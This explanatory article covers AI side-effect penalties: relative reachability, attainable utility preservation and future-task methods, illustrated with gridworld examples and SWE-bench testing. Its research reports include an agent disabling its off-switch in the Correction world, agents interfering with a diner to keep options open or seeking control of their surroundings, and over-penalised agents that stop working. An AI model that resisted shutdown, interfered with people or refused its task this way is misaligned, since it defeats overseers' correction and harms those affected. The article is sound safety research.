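# Measuring an agent's side effects by the goals and tasks that remain achievable

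## What is a side effect, and why judge it by what can still be done afterwards?

In research on artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to its environment and that its task did not require. DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined the term this way on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that edits files. In the textbook example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase on the direct path. Walking through the vase is slightly faster, but the robot could have gone around it, so breaking the vase is a side effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds an example from software, in which an agent assigned to remove a computer virus also deletes files it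 didn't need to delete.

A cooking robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette has not caused a side effect, because the task requires broken eggs. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, uses a broader definition that counts any change the goal did not explicitly prescribe, harmful or not. Read literally, that includes the broken eggs. Most proposed measures try to capture the narrower sense, which excludes changes the task needed.

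Side effects matter largely because they can limit what can be done afterwards. For example, nobody can put flowers in a broken vase or open a deleted file. Several methods therefore score damage by how well an agent could still pursue other goals from the state it has left behind. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses randomly generated goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses tasks that somebody might set later. Both methods are appealing because nobody has to list objects such as vases or files in advance.

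### Why a list of forbidden effects runs out

An obvious way to limit side effects is to name them in advance, as Weld and Etzioni (1994) did in *The First Law of Robotics*. They imagined a software robot whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up to tape. To prevent this, they proposed hand-written rules. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids the agent ever to make some condition false. For example, it may forbid deleting a file unless a copy is on tape. This rule overrides the user's order, so the agent must refuse if it has no other way to free the space. A "restore" rule asks only that the agent put things back when it has finished, for instance by recompressing the files it opened, and it gives way if it conflicts with the order. Such rules cover only the side effects that their writer foresaw.

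*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) first stated the problem of side effects for machine learning. A designer can penalise a robot for knocking over a vase, but the robot could do many other kinds of harm, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. An objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The paper also gives reasons to hope for a general solution. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, and since people have usually arranged the world more or less as they like it, an unplanned change is more likely to make things worse than better.

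In a footnote they linked all this to the frame problem, a puzzle about describing actions in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two formulas: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red block blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that the block is blue and in the garden. But the formulas only imply that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving a block changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add a formula for every non-effect, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M times N extra formulas.

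Logicians have more or less solved this technical version by formalising a default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This doesn't solve the problem of side effects, because the default is a rule for predicting the world. A robot on course to hit the vase may correctly predict that it will break the vase, but its objective has no term for the vase. A designer who tries to write down such terms faces the same endless list.

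### A kitchen with six states

The proposed measures come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A robot works on a strip of kitchen floor with three squares in a row, called left, middle and corner. A crate stands on the middle square, in front of the stove, and there is one egg. The robot has to move the crate out of the way and make an omelette. It can push the crate left and later push it back. If it pushes the crate into the corner, the crate stays there permanently, because the robot can't get behind it to push it out.

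A **state** is a complete description of the world at one moment. If we ignore the robot's position, a state here is the crate's square and whether the egg is whole, which makes six states. An **action** is something the agent can do in one step: push left, push right, break the egg, or do nothing (the **no-op**). A **policy** is a rule that picks an action in every state. A **reward function** assigns a number to each situation or action and so defines a goal. The **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 today. The states, actions, reward function and discount factor, together with the rules for how actions change states, make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal model in the field.

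A goal unrelated to omelettes might give a reward of 1 as soon as the crate stands on the left square. The **attainable utility** of a goal, also called its optimal value, is the most reward an agent could collect for it from its current state. With the crate in the middle, the attainable utility is 0.9, because one push earns the reward. With the crate in the corner, it is 0. A **Q-value** is the most reward the agent could collect if it first took a particular action. From the middle, pushing left has a Q-value of 0.9, the no-op has 0.81 because the push comes a step later, and pushing right has 0. Attainable utility preservation builds its penalty from differences like the one between the no-op's 0.81 and the 0 for pushing right.

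### Three ways to score the damage

The simplest score is a **state distance**, which measures how different the world is from how it started. In the kitchen, this is the number of squares the crate has moved, plus one if the egg is broken. A **reversibility score** is instead a penalty of 1 if no sequence of actions leads back to the starting state, and 0 otherwise. **Relative reachability**, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, covers every state, not just the starting one. In its simplest form, it is the share of all states that the agent could have reached had it done nothing but can no longer reach.

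| What the robot leaves | State distance | Reversibility penalty | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate left, egg whole | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate in corner, egg whole | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Crate in middle, egg broken | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Crate left, egg broken | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Crate in corner, egg broken | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |

To make the omelette, the robot must break an egg and clear the stove, which will leave the crate either on the left or in the corner. Suppose the omelette is worth 50 points and each step subtracts one. The corner route takes five steps and the left route takes seven, so they score 45 and 43 before any side-effect penalty. Krakovna and colleagues subtract the side-effect score multiplied by a weight β, which the designer chooses. For simplicity, this example subtracts the penalty only once, at the end.

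With state distance, the totals are 45 − 2β for the corner and 43 − 2β for the left route. With the reversibility score, they are 45 − β and 43 − β. The corner has the higher total under both measures, whatever the weight β. With relative reachability, the totals are 45 − 0.83β and 43 − 0.5β, so the left route has the higher total once β exceeds 6, and the omelette is still worth making until β reaches 86.

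State distance fails here because a crate that has moved one square gets the same score whether or not anybody can move it back. Krakovna (2018), in the blog post *AI Safety*, points out that distance is also symmetric, so an agent would be penalized as much for saving a vase from destruction as for breaking one. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the variables and metric the designer chooses.

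Reversibility does better as long as the task itself is reversible. In the table, it separates a crate on the left from a crate in the corner when the egg is whole. Once the robot has broken the egg, it can't return to the starting state, so the penalty is at its maximum and nothing the robot does afterwards can increase it. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an agent with this penalty gets the same score for breaking an egg and for setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna's blog post calls a closely related problem the "what the hell effect".

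The kitchen simplifies a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which a box blocks the way to a goal on a small grid. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent sees a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 per step. A second score, hidden from the agent, also subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the corner path earns 45 in visible reward but 35 on the hidden score, while the longer path earns 43 on both.

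On this grid, Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each kind of penalty and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They rescaled the scores so that 1 stands for the safe detour and 0 for the corner. The agent scored 0 both without a penalty and with the reversibility penalty. The reversibility penalty didn't help because pushing the box in either direction leaves the agent on the far side of it, so the exact starting position is out of reach on both paths. With relative reachability, the agent scored close to 1.

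The reported result for each penalty uses the best of eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, chosen by the hidden score. The success of relative reachability therefore shows that a good weight exists, but a designer without access to the hidden score might not find it. The failure of reversibility is the firmer finding, because it still scored 0 with the same tuning.

### Relative reachability, defined

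The full definition has two parts. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. If the agent can't get there at all, R is 0. The relative reachability penalty then compares the current state with a **baseline**, the state that serves as the point of comparison, for example the state had the agent done nothing:

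penalty = (1 / number of states) × the sum, over every state s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The "max" means that only losses count, so making some states easier to reach doesn't offset cutting off others. In the kitchen nothing moves by itself, so the baseline is just the starting state. When other people act too, choosing the baseline becomes a separate problem.

With γ = 1 the formula counts states, which gives the last column of the table. A lower γ also penalizes delay. This answers an objection Daniel Filan raised when he interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, that the robot could just mend the vase. It may be able to, but mending takes time, and until then every state with an intact vase is further away than it would have been. Suppose we leave out the egg, so that the kitchen has only three states, and set γ to 0.9. Pushing the crate left now gets a penalty of about 0.06, because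 the middle and corner squares are each one push further away. Wedging it in the corner gets a penalty of about 0.63, ten times as much.

In the table, wedging the crate scores worse (0.67) than breaking the egg (0.50) because of how the states are counted, not because anyone decided that crates matter more than eggs. Adding a fourth square to the strip raises the crate's penalty to 0.75 and leaves the egg's unchanged. The measure therefore still depends on how one describes the world, which was a complaint against state distance. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, and on AXRP Krakovna doubted that a useful impact measure could do without any information about human preferences. Krakovna and colleagues also acknowledged that the exact calculation, which needs the reachability between every pair of states, is infeasible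 beyond gridworlds.

Relative reachability is the direct predecessor of methods that measure damage by which goals can still be achieved. Being able to reach a state is the same as being able to achieve the goal "get to this state". Turner and colleagues widened the set of goals from reaching particular states to arbitrary reward functions, with relative reachability as a special case.

### Agents that work on software

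A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing commands, reading the output, and editing files until it judges the task finished. A repository, the folder that holds a software project's code and its history, has too many possible states to list in a table like the kitchen's. Software developers check for damage by running tests instead.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the benchmark that set the pattern. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the code as it stood before the maintainers dealt with it. The agent receives both and returns a patch, a set of edits to the code. Jimenez and colleagues ran each project's tests before and after applying the maintainers' own fix, and used two kinds of test to check patches. **Fail-to-pass** tests failed before the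 fix and passed after it, so they check that the patch meets the request. **Pass-to-pass** tests passed both times, so they check that the patch has not broken what already worked. A problem counts as solved only if every test of both kinds passes. The median problem has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The model sees none of them, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

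The fail-to-pass test checks that the robot has crossed the room, and the other 51 check that the vases are unbroken. This is a demanding side-effect measure by the standards of gridworlds, but the pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the maintainers changed as part of their fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly? (2025)* reports that the same is true of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers vetted. The average project has about 3,000 non-test files. If a patch passes the selected tests but breaks a feature tested in another file, the benchmark counts it as a success.

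The tests are also flawed. The best scores rose from 1.96 per cent on the full benchmark in 2023 to 80.9 per cent on the Verified subset by February 2026, and OpenAI then stopped reporting Verified scores. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. It had also found that the leading models had been trained on some of the solutions. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the newer tasks are broken too. Some of their tests are so strict that they reject correct work, and others cover too little to catch an incomplete fix.

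Better tests would fix much of this, but they would still check the code only when the agent hands it over. A patch can pass all 51 pass-to-pass tests and still copy the same logic into four places, or hard-code a value that the next feature will need to vary. Everything that worked before still works, so the problem appears only when somebody attempts the next change.

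## How does attainable utility preservation score an action with random goals?

In the kitchen example, one goal, getting the crate onto the left square, was enough to tell a good push from a bad one. But a designer had to choose that goal, and a designer who thinks of the crate may overlook other things, such as the eggs. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), avoids this problem by drawing reward functions at random. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue them.

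Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant for situations where designers watch what an agent does and then correct its reward function, since they rarely write the right one at the first attempt. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place before the correction, the loss is small, but if it wrecks an expensive machine, correcting the reward function won't repair the machine. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward function, but nobody has written that function yet. AUP instead protects the agent's ability to pursue other goals, in the hope that this also protects its ability to pursue the correct one.

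### Three formulas

The designer starts with a finite set of N auxiliary reward functions. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, each function gives every state a random number between 0 and 1. In the kitchen, which has six states, one such function might give 0.71 to the state with the crate on the left and the egg whole, and 0.08 to the state with the crate in the corner and the egg broken. The blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* calls these goals "nonsensical garbage", and they are meant to contain no information about crates, vases or people. Turner added on AXRP that a little information does get in through the comparison with doing nothing, which assumes that inaction leaves the agent able to do the right thing later.

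Write Q_i(s, a) for the Q-value of auxiliary function i when the agent takes action a in state s. The penalty is the total change in these Q-values compared with the no-op:

Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all N functions, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

Taking the absolute value drops the sign of each difference, so a gain in ability is penalized as much as an equal loss. Nobody minds if the agent becomes better at the correct goal, but Turner and colleagues penalized gains partly because an agent that avoids its own shutdown gains ability, and they wanted that to count against it.

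The size of a Q-value is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 1,000 doesn't change which actions are best for any of the goals, but it makes the penalty 1,000 times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scale term, the total of the Q-values for doing nothing:

Scale(s) = the sum, over all N functions, of Q_i(s, no-op)

The result, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), comes off the task reward R:

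R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent then tries to maximise R_AUP instead of R. There is no penalty when λ is 0, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

### Learning the Q-values

The agent doesn't know the Q-values in advance. Turner and colleagues had it learn them by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action. Here the agent keeps one table for each auxiliary function and another for R_AUP. Whenever it takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, it updates every table i as follows:

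target = R_i(s, a) + γ × the highest Q_i(s′, a′) over all next actions a′

new Q_i(s, a) = old Q_i(s, a) + α × (target − old Q_i(s, a))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Suppose the old estimate is 3, the step brings a reward of 0.5, and the best estimate from the new state is 4. With a discount factor of 0.996, the target is 0.5 + 0.996 × 4 = 4.484. If α is 0.5, the estimate moves to 3.742, and if α is 1, it moves to 4.484.

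Each step of experience updates all the tables at once. The agent uses whatever it observes to estimate how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal, without ever setting out to pursue one.

Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning on R_AUP converges, even though R_AUP depends on auxiliary tables that are still changing while the agent learns. Standard Q-learning theory guarantees that each auxiliary table converges. Once every entry in the N tables is within ε/(2N) of its final value, the penalty is within ε of its own final value, because each of its N terms uses two entries. The scale also converges and stays above zero, so the ratio of penalty to scale converges, and so does R_AUP. Q-learning on a reward that stays close to its final value ends up with Q-values close to those for the final reward, and the gap shrinks to zero as the reward converges.

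The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state while gradually coming to favour the best one. The learning rates must also shrink over time, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The experiments kept the learning rate α at 1, which breaks the condition on the squares. This probably did little harm, because the gridworlds are deterministic. An action in a given state always has the same result, so overwriting an old estimate with a new one loses nothing.

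More importantly, the theorem guarantees that the agent learns the right Q-values for R_AUP, but not that an agent maximising R_AUP will leave the vase alone. The proof holds even for a useless set of auxiliary functions, or for λ = 0, where there is no penalty. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training, since the penalty only shapes the policy the agent eventually learns.

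### A vase, with numbers

In this example, the robot has to cross a room with a vase on the direct path, and it has three auxiliary goals. The Q-values below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | After λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step through the vase | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.267 | 0.179 |
| Step of the detour | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.018 |

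The scale is 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. Breaking the vase doesn't change the Q-value for goal 1. Goal 2 happens to have high numbers for states in which the vase is whole, so its Q-value falls from 5 to 2, and the Q-value for goal 3 falls by 1. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, which comes to 4/15 × 0.67, or about 0.179. A step of the detour moves the robot slightly further from the squares with high numbers under the three goals. Its penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, which comes to 0.4/15 × 0.67, or about 0.018.

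Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side, and the detour takes two steps longer. With a discount factor of 0.996, the delay reduces that reward by 1 − 0.996², or about 0.008. Without a penalty, this small difference is enough reason to break the vase. With the penalty, breaking the vase lowers the robot's return by 0.179, and the detour lowers it by 0.018 + 0.008 = 0.026. This comparison slightly favors the detour, because it counts the penalty for only one step and the robot is penalized for every step. If the detour takes three such steps before the last one, which both routes share, it lowers the return by about 0.062, a third as much as breaking the vase.

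The scaled penalty can change even when the goals don't. Suppose we add 0.04 to every auxiliary reward. Every state gains equally, so the goals stay the same. But with a discount factor of 0.996, an extra 0.04 at every step forever adds 0.04/0.004 = 10 to each Q-value. The no-op Q-values become 14, 15 and 16, so the scale, which is their total, rises to 45. The penalty for breaking the vase is still 4, so the scaled penalty drops from 0.267 to 0.089. Turner and colleagues offer another scale that avoids this, the penalty of some mild action. If we divide by the 0.4 penalty of a detour step, breaking the vase scores 10 before and after the change, but the designer has to choose which action counts as mild. The experiments in their paper used the total of the no-op Q-values.

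### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five gridworlds, small grids on which the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. They designed one, called Correction, and took the other four from earlier work. One of those four, Options, is the box puzzle of Leike and colleagues.

| World | What earns the reward of 1 | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reaching the goal square | Pushing a crate into a corner for good |
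| Damage | Reaching the goal square | Bumping into a person who is pacing to and fro |
| Correction | Reaching the goal square | Disabling an off-switch that would end the episode after two steps |
| Offset | Taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end | Putting the vase back on the belt afterwards |
| Interference | Reaching the goal square | Blocking a pallet that is on its way to a person |

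Each world has a factory example. In Options, the robot shouldn't jam objects where they are hard to get out, and in Damage, it shouldn't injure the workers. In Correction, the designers notice that the robot is painting vases the wrong colour and want to stop it. The remaining two worlds test for badly designed penalties. An agent with no penalty passes both, because it has no reason to return a rescued vase to the belt or block a pallet. A badly designed penalty can give it such a reason, depending mostly on the baseline.

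In each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary functions at random and trained the agent for 6,000 episodes. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, when the off-switch took effect, or after 20 steps. The agent moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes. For the last 2,000, it took the action with the highest estimated Q-value for R_AUP, except on one step in five, when it moved at random. They then scored the agent without random moves and averaged the results over 50 trials. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67.

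The score is the task reward minus a penalty of 2 if the agent causes the side effect. The agent never sees this penalty. It scores 1 if it reaches the goal without causing the side effect, −1 if it causes the side effect on the way to the goal, and 0 if it neither reaches the goal nor causes the side effect. In Correction, 0 is the best possible score, because the agent can't reach the goal without first disabling its off-switch.

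The AUP agent got the best outcome in every world except Correction, where it disabled the switch. After a single no-op, the agent still has one step left to disable the switch, so the Q-values for disabling it now and for waiting are nearly equal, and the penalty almost vanishes. A longer comparison, which is a matter of baseline choice, fixes this. A Q-learner with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner and walked into the person.

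Krakovna and colleagues tested their own version of the attainable-utility penalty on the same box puzzle. It scored close to the maximum whichever baseline they used, though they again used the hidden score to choose the penalty's weight.

### How many goals, how far ahead, how strict

Turner and colleagues then varied the three settings that a designer has to choose: the number of auxiliary functions, the discount factor and λ.

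The experiments used thirty random functions, but Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that "merely five sufficed". If the ability to pursue one goal had nothing to do with the ability to pursue another, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble the correct goal. Five isn't a clean threshold, though. *Attainable Utility Preservation* reports that, as the number of functions shrank, results got worse fastest in Options, which has far more states than the other worlds. These worlds are also very small (Correction has about 19 states), so the sweep can't show how many random goals a larger one would need.

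The discount factor γ determines the size of the penalty for an ordinary step. Suppose an auxiliary goal's only reward lies on a distant square. A step away from it, compared with standing still, delays the reward by one step and so multiplies its value by γ. The value falls by 0.4 per cent if γ is 0.996 and by half if γ is 0.5. With a low discount factor, ordinary movement therefore incurs a large penalty, which hardly differs from the penalty for a disastrous action. In Options, the best value was about 0.996. Performance was worse at values closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

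With λ, both ends cause trouble. In Options, small values let the side effect back in, because the scaled penalty no longer outweighs the time saved. Above 1, the agent never ends an episode by reaching the goal, in any of the worlds and with any set of random functions. That uniform cut-off follows from the formulas. When the agent steps onto the goal square, the episode ends and no auxiliary goal can earn anything more, so Q_i(s, a) is 0 for every i. The penalty is then

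the sum of |0 − Q_i(s, no-op)| = the sum of Q_i(s, no-op) = Scale(s).

Penalty divided by scale is exactly 1, and since the goal pays 1, the reward for finishing is

R_AUP = 1 − λ × 1 = 1 − λ.

With the default λ of 0.67, finishing is worth 0.33. Above λ = 1, its value is negative, and since doing nothing always has a penalty of 0, the agent prefers to stay away from the goal. This is also the only range in which the agent did not disable the off-switch in Correction, because it had no reason to keep running once the goal was not worth reaching.

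Auxiliary rewards are never negative, so an action can't destroy more ability than the agent had, and the scaled penalty for an action that only reduces ability can't exceed λ. Ending the episode already incurs this maximum penalty. If the task reward is 10 instead of 1 and λ stays at 0.67, the penalty for a single act of destruction, however large, is still at most 0.67. Turner and colleagues show that multiplying the task reward by some factor requires multiplying λ by the same factor to keep the behaviour unchanged, so a value such as 0.67 is meaningful only relative to the size of the task reward.

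In his thesis, Turner advises designers to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. This works well in the vase example because the range of suitable values is wide. If we count the penalty on every step, including the last, the robot stays put when λ is above about 0.93, takes the detour below that, and goes through the vase only when λ falls below about 0.04. The range is wide because the penalty for breaking the vase is ten times the penalty for an ordinary step.

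If every ordinary step in the example disturbed the auxiliary goals as much as breaking the vase does, the detour would be both longer and more heavily penalised than the direct path. The robot would stay put when λ is above about 0.79 and go straight through the vase at any lower value. A designer lowering λ step by step would find no setting in between that makes it take the detour. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) expect this problem wherever the environment is highly sensitive to typical actions such as moving. In a chaotic world, a single step changes the future about as much as a serious accident does, so the penalty can't distinguish the two. The five gridworlds are far from chaotic, which makes them a favourable test of Turner's advice.

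### Versions without the scale

Later versions of the formula are simpler. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, who moved to a much larger game world, average over the auxiliary functions and drop the scale:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / N) × the sum, over all N functions, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

The penalty of Krakovna and colleagues also averages over goals without dividing by a scale, so adding more goals doesn't in itself make the penalty bigger. But without the scale, the size of the Q-values matters again, and a λ from one version can't be reused in the other. In the vase example, the average penalty for breaking the vase is 4/3, so a λ of 0.67 would now subtract 0.89 instead of 0.179. The cut-off also drops from λ = 1 to λ = 0.2. The three no-op Q-values average 5, so finishing the task is worth 1 − 5λ, and the robot would refuse to finish at any higher λ. In the 2020 experiments,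 Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1. When they let it rise to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts the penalty to an agent that can't see the whole state and has only a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. The penalty is the average change, from before an action to after it, in the reward the agent expects from each auxiliary function. Each function's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty does too and needs no scaling. Nayebi's single-step version compares rewards in the states themselves, not Q-values, so it detects a lost option only if one of the functions directly rewards having it. One of his examples is a function that gives a reward of 1 when the off-switch works and 0 when it doesn't.

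Nayebi also changes how the penalty trades off against the task. His design has five terms, which are, in order of priority, waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, low impact, and the task. He spaces the weights so widely that no gain on the task can outweigh an impact, even if the task gives a reward of 10 when the designer expected 1. This only works if the task reward has a known upper limit, because the weight on low impact has to exceed the weight on the task by a factor proportional to that limit.

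## How can tasks that may come later define a side effect?

Attainable utility preservation protects the ability to pursue goals that nobody has. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues started instead from the idea that side effects matter because they limit what people can do afterwards. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said that a broken vase wouldn't matter at all in a throwaway environment, where nothing happens after the robot has crossed the room. A designer can then define the tasks that might come later, which looks easier than defining side effects.

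### Two tasks in one world

The agent faces two tasks, one after the other. It knows the first but learns nothing about the second until the first is over. Nobody resets the world in between, so the second task starts from whatever state the agent has left. If the agent leaves broken glass on the floor, the glass is still there when the second task starts.

In each possible future task, the agent must reach one particular goal state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues made every state equally likely to be the goal. They argued that such simple tasks are enough because more complicated ones can often be broken down into them. For example, an agent that has left two vases whole can also do a task that needs both.

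As with reachability, a goal that is n steps away is worth γ^n, and a goal the agent can never reach is worth 0. The score for a state s is then

future-task score(s) = the sum, over every goal i, of F(i) × γ^(number of steps from s to goal i)

where F(i) is the probability that goal i comes up. When the current task ends, the agent receives this score, multiplied by a weight β, on top of its task reward. At each earlier step it receives a share of 1 − γ of the same amount. That share comes from reading the discount factor as the chance that the task goes on for another step. If γ is 0.9, there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that the current task stops there and the next one begins.

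All this happens on paper. The agent never attempts a second task, and only estimates how far away each goal would be.

In the six-state kitchen, suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has just made its omelette. If the crate stands on the left square, the robot can still reach three goal states, all with a broken egg, and they are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The three states with a whole egg are worth 0, so the score, which is the average over all six, is 0.45. If the crate is wedged in the corner, the only goal the robot can still reach is the state the kitchen is already in, and the score is 0.17. An untouched kitchen scores 0.89.

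The corner route earned 45 points and the left route 43. If the future-task score is counted once, at the end, the left route scores higher when β exceeds about 7, and the omelette is worth making until β reaches about 99. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its task. A designer can find that value by watching whether the agent completes the task. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues had tuned β on a hidden score, so the later experiments are a fairer test.

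Reversibility is a special case of this score. Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the starting state is the same as giving it only one possible future task, whose goal is that state. A uniform distribution includes the starting state as one goal among many, so even after the egg is broken, the score still depends on what happens to the crate through the other goals.

### The diner's sushi

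The score falls when a goal becomes unreachable, whoever is responsible, so the agent may interfere with what others do in order to protect its score. In one example, a restaurant's conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry diner at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's task is to walk to a certain square. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, every goal state that contains it is out of reach. The agent can prevent that loss by taking the dish off the belt, which leaves the diner hungry.

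This is interference, and Krakovna and colleagues gave it a formal definition. They choose a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing, and set the task reward to zero, so that only the future-task reward remains. An interference incentive exists if some other policy then collects more reward from the starting state than the baseline policy does. The reasoning is that the agent should depart from the default only for the sake of its task, so an agent without a task should leave things alone.

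The smallest example has two states, which we can call uneaten and eaten. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from uneaten to eaten and can't go back. The agent can also hold on to the sushi, which keeps both goals open, since it can always let the diner eat later. Working through the sums, holding on pays better whenever

F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) × F(eaten).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the diner gets to eat only if the "eaten" goal is at least ten times as likely as the "uneaten" one. With 0.99, it must be at least a hundred times as likely. Interference therefore occurs here under a range of task distributions, always including the uniform one. Krakovna said on AXRP that, on a larger scale, such an agent may have an incentive to take control of its surroundings, to keep them stable and stop people from removing options.

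### An agent that waits

The remedy is to give credit only for goals that would have been achievable by default. After the agent has taken T steps, the baseline state is the one the baseline policy would have reached in T steps from the same starting state. (Attainable utility preservation instead restarts the comparison at every step.) Two hypothetical agents then receive the same future task. One starts from the state our agent has reached, and the other, the reference agent, starts from the baseline state. The reward comes only when both have reached the goal, so whichever arrives first has to wait.

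If our agent needs n steps to reach a goal and the reference agent needs n′, the goal is worth γ^max(n, n′) to our agent. In a deterministic environment, this is the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. In the restaurant example, the reference agent starts after the diner has eaten, so it can never reach a goal that contains the sushi. Those goals are therefore worth 0 to our agent too, and it earns nothing by taking the dish.

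The baseline policy doesn't have to be safe or clever. Bad things may happen while the agent does nothing, but the agent didn't cause them, and the comparison with the baseline is meant to exclude them.

Suppose a robot has broken a vase and taken the sushi off the belt. If it had done nothing, the vase would be whole and the diner would have eaten. The example uses four equally likely goal states, a discount factor of 0.9 and invented step counts.

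| Goal state | Steps for the agent | Steps from the baseline | Agent's value | Baseline's value | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken, sushi eaten, robot at the door | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Vase broken, sushi eaten, robot at the counter | 2 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Vase whole, sushi eaten | unreachable | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Vase broken, sushi uneaten | 2 | unreachable | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
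| **Average** | | | **0.63** | **0.610** | **0.407** |

Without the filter, the robot scores 0.63, slightly more than the 0.610 it would have had for doing nothing, because the gain from keeping the sushi from the diner outweighs the loss from the vase. With the filter, its score drops to 0.407, because it gets no credit for the sushi or for being a step closer to the counter than it would have been. Attainable utility preservation would penalise that last gain instead of just leaving it out.

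### The same penalty by another route

The gap between 0.610 and 0.407 is 0.2025 before rounding. Relative reachability gives the same number. Only the third goal has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline state, by 0.81, and 0.81 divided by four goals is 0.2025. This is no accident of the example. For any two numbers, the smaller one equals the second minus whatever the second has over the first, so in a deterministic world with equally likely goals

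filtered score = baseline's own score − relative reachability penalty.

The agent cannot change the baseline's score at a given moment, so maximising the filtered score is the same as minimising the penalty.

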